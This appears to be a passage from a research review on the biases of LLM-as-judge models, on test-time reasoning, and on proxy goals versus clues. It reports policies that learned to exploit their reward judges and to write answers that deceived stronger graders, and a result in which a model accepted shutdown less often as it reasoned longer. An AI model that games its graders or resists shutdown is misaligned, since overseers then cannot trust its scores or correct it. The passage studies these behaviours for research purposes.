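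The most detailed comparison is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026). They tested eight one-pass decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer, and five recent language models that write a short explanation before the verdict. To separate bias from chance, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that differed between the two runs. They called a model biased if a cue clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond that share.

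| Cue | Biased one-pass models (of 8) | Biased judges that explain first (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 8 | 0 |
| Claimed majority | 5 | 0 |
| Name of a famous model | 3 | 0 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 3 | 5 |

Two of the one-pass models are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges that explained first. A claimed majority changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance when it explained first, compared with 26% and 27% for the two one-pass versions. We would expect this if a lack of written reasoning caused the reliance on easy cues. But the one-pass versions also had extra training and received their questions in a different format, and Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which of these differences mattered. The padding result was the opposite, since the judges that explained first more often marked down a good answer for being long.

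### Training against a judge

A judge model can score a fixed set of answers well and still have weaknesses that show up when another model is trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one-pass and reasoning judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used each judge as the reward for training other language models and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results.

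Models trained with one-pass judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from their judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger one-pass judges, with up to 14 billion weights, only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion weights kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't explain the difference, because the 14-billion-parameter one-pass judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Written marking criteria raised the one-pass judge's agreement to 89.7, but models still learned to exploit the judge. Judges that reasoned for about 40 tokens before scoring were easier to exploit than those that reasoned for about 200, and those that reasoned for about 1,000 gave the best results.

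Two further results weaken this evidence that extra serial computation gives a judge a better standard. Reasoning judges that hadn't trained on gpt-oss-120b's own written reasoning failed in the same way as one-pass judges, so more computation wasn't enough. The apparently successful models had also learned to write answers that also deceived gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which scores a widely used benchmark, so better judges had mostly led to more effective deception.

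### When longer reasoning makes things worse

More reasoning can lead a model away from a good rule of thumb. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt largely fixed this. The model lacked information about which habits matter, and it couldn't get that information by reasoning for longer.

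In another test, models had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a text that also contained irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distractions in the text, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about 70 per cent in its shortest attempts and 30 per cent in its longest. Long reasoning may not have caused R1's errors, because an attempt can run long when the model has already made a mistake. The drop also didn't appear when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

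The results varied a lot between models, all of which are now more than a year old. OpenAI's o3 was mostly steady on the counting test. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

Gema and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations to ask models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 per cent. Answers about imaginary situations are weak evidence of what a model would do, and so of its goals. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

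### Clues and standards

A network that judges answers and favours long ones might be using length as its standard, which would resemble a proxy goal, or only as a clue to quality, which would be a problem of accuracy. When the network has good evidence about quality, length should matter little if it was only a clue, but as much as before if it was the standard.

Lukassen and colleagues found that, for most cues, 30 per cent of verdicts flipped when the one-pass model had originally given its choice a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent did when the probability was above 0.9. These cues therefore behaved like clues. However, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding an invented citation to it each overturned even confident verdicts, and affected the judges that explain first about as much as the one-pass models. Written reasoning therefore didn't help with the cues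 that look most like standards, though an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and a judge has good reason to distrust an invented citation.

Most of the evidence from reward models is therefore about accuracy. A reward model doesn't choose actions, so it has no goal of its own in the usual sense, although training another model against it can turn its errors into that model's goal. The CoinRun and maze experiments are about goals, at least as inferred from behaviour, but they kept computation fixed.

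An experiment could combine the two by training agents of different depths in mazes where a chain of signs identifies the rewarded door, which is red 95 per cent of the time. Shallow agents might follow the colour because they can't read the whole chain in one pass. Researchers could then test the agents in mazes where a single sign points to a blue door, since even the shallowest agent can read one sign. An agent that had used colour as a clue to the rewarded door should go to the blue door, while an agent with a proxy goal would still go to a red one.
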